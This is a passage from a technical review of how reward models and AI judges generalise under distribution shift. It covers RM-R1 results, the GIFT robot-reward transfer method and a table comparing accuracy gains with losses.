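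The choice of base model can also matter more than the reward training. On the three main subjects of RM-Bench, training with the RM-R1 method added 3.9 points to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 2.5 to the DeepSeek reasoning model. Without reward training, the DeepSeek model was already 7.4 points ahead of Qwen, and on maths it beat every trained Qwen judge in the comparison. But on the safety and maths parts of *RewardBench 2*, the untrained DeepSeek model was nearly ten points behind Qwen.

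Longer reasoning also accounts for part of the gains. When Su and colleagues added the criteria that only the specialists see, average accuracy rose by 1.7 points, but the judgements became 26% longer. Liu and colleagues collected comparisons that hold the base model fixed, and in these, writing out the reasoning helped almost as much on familiar problems as on new ones. The current evidence therefore suggests that these judges are more accurate in general, with only a small additional advantage under shift.

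This matters more to someone deciding how to train a judge for a new subject than to someone who just wants the most accurate one, because a different base model may help more than a better training method.

### A test with robots

The same problem occurs when a robot learns a reward from demonstrations. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person showing a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The robot may learn a reward for packing paintbrushes, which won't help it pack modelling clay for the next class.

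Their method leaves the learned reward unchanged and translates the new situation into a familiar one. First, the language model GPT-4o compares the person's demonstrations with ordinary robot movements in the same scenes and writes down the likely intent, such as "pack art supplies". When new objects appear, GPT-4o decides whether each one is relevant to that intent. It maps a relevant object to the training object with the same role and treats any other as a distractor. If f is this mapping and ξ a sequence of states, the new reward is

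R_new(ξ) = R(f(ξ))

The clay therefore gets the reward the robot learned for the paintbrush. Matching objects by appearance would instead pick a dish scrubber, and matching by name would pick a toothbrush.

In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, the method chose the better of two movements more often than methods based on visual or verbal similarity. It also worked on a real robot arm. These results support the idea that a reward transfers better when it depends on the purpose behind the demonstrations.

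The method relies on GPT-4o, rather than the reward, to generalise. A demonstration with a paintbrush fits both "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies", but clay belongs only to the first. If GPT-4o infers the wrong intent, the robot will consistently do the wrong thing with new objects. The mapping also changes only what the objects are, so it can't correct a reward that was wrong about positions or movements. Text has no equally clear set of objects to swap, so it is hard to say how well the approach would work for judging answers.

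### How the gains compare with the losses

The table gives the improvement in accuracy, in percentage points, on data like the training data and on other data.

| Method | Compared with | Familiar data | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-generation loss, 400,000 pairs | Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.1 | 6.4 and 2.2 |
| Ensemble of three, 400,000 pairs | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.7 | 3.4 and 2.5 |
| Specialists, then student | Untrained base | 8.8 | 1.6 |
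| OpenReward | RRM-7B | 37.0 | 0.4 |

The first two methods helped more on other data than on familiar data, while the last two helped far more on familiar data. This is partly because the comparisons differ. The first two rows compare reward models trained on the same pairs, so the extra accuracy comes from the method. In the last two rows, the new judge was also trained on data that the model it is compared with was not, and most of that advantage disappears on other data.

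Gains of two to six points are about the size of the smaller losses under shift. Translating the summaries lowered one reward model's score by 6.6 points, and training on a different helpfulness dataset lowered scores by an average of about 8.4. Paraphrasing lowered several leading models' scores by between 8 and 16. These gains and losses come from different models and tests, so subtracting a gain from a loss would not show how much of the loss a method recovers.

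The image study comes closest to measuring how much of the performance drop a method recovers. Giving more weight to the pairs that the shortcut got wrong recovered 10.4 of the 23.3 points the models lost out of distribution. For the text-generation loss, nobody trained a comparison model on HHH-Alignment or MT-Bench. The ordinary reward model also did about as well on those sets as on its own held-out data, so it isn't clear that there was a large drop to recover.

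The evidence for ensembles and weight averaging comes mostly from prompts like those in training. The main experiments change the responses, through best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, but keep the task and the standard for judging responses the same. They show that these methods can help a reward model tolerate more optimisation on familiar tasks, but provide much less evidence about whether the methods help it transfer from Reddit posts to news articles.
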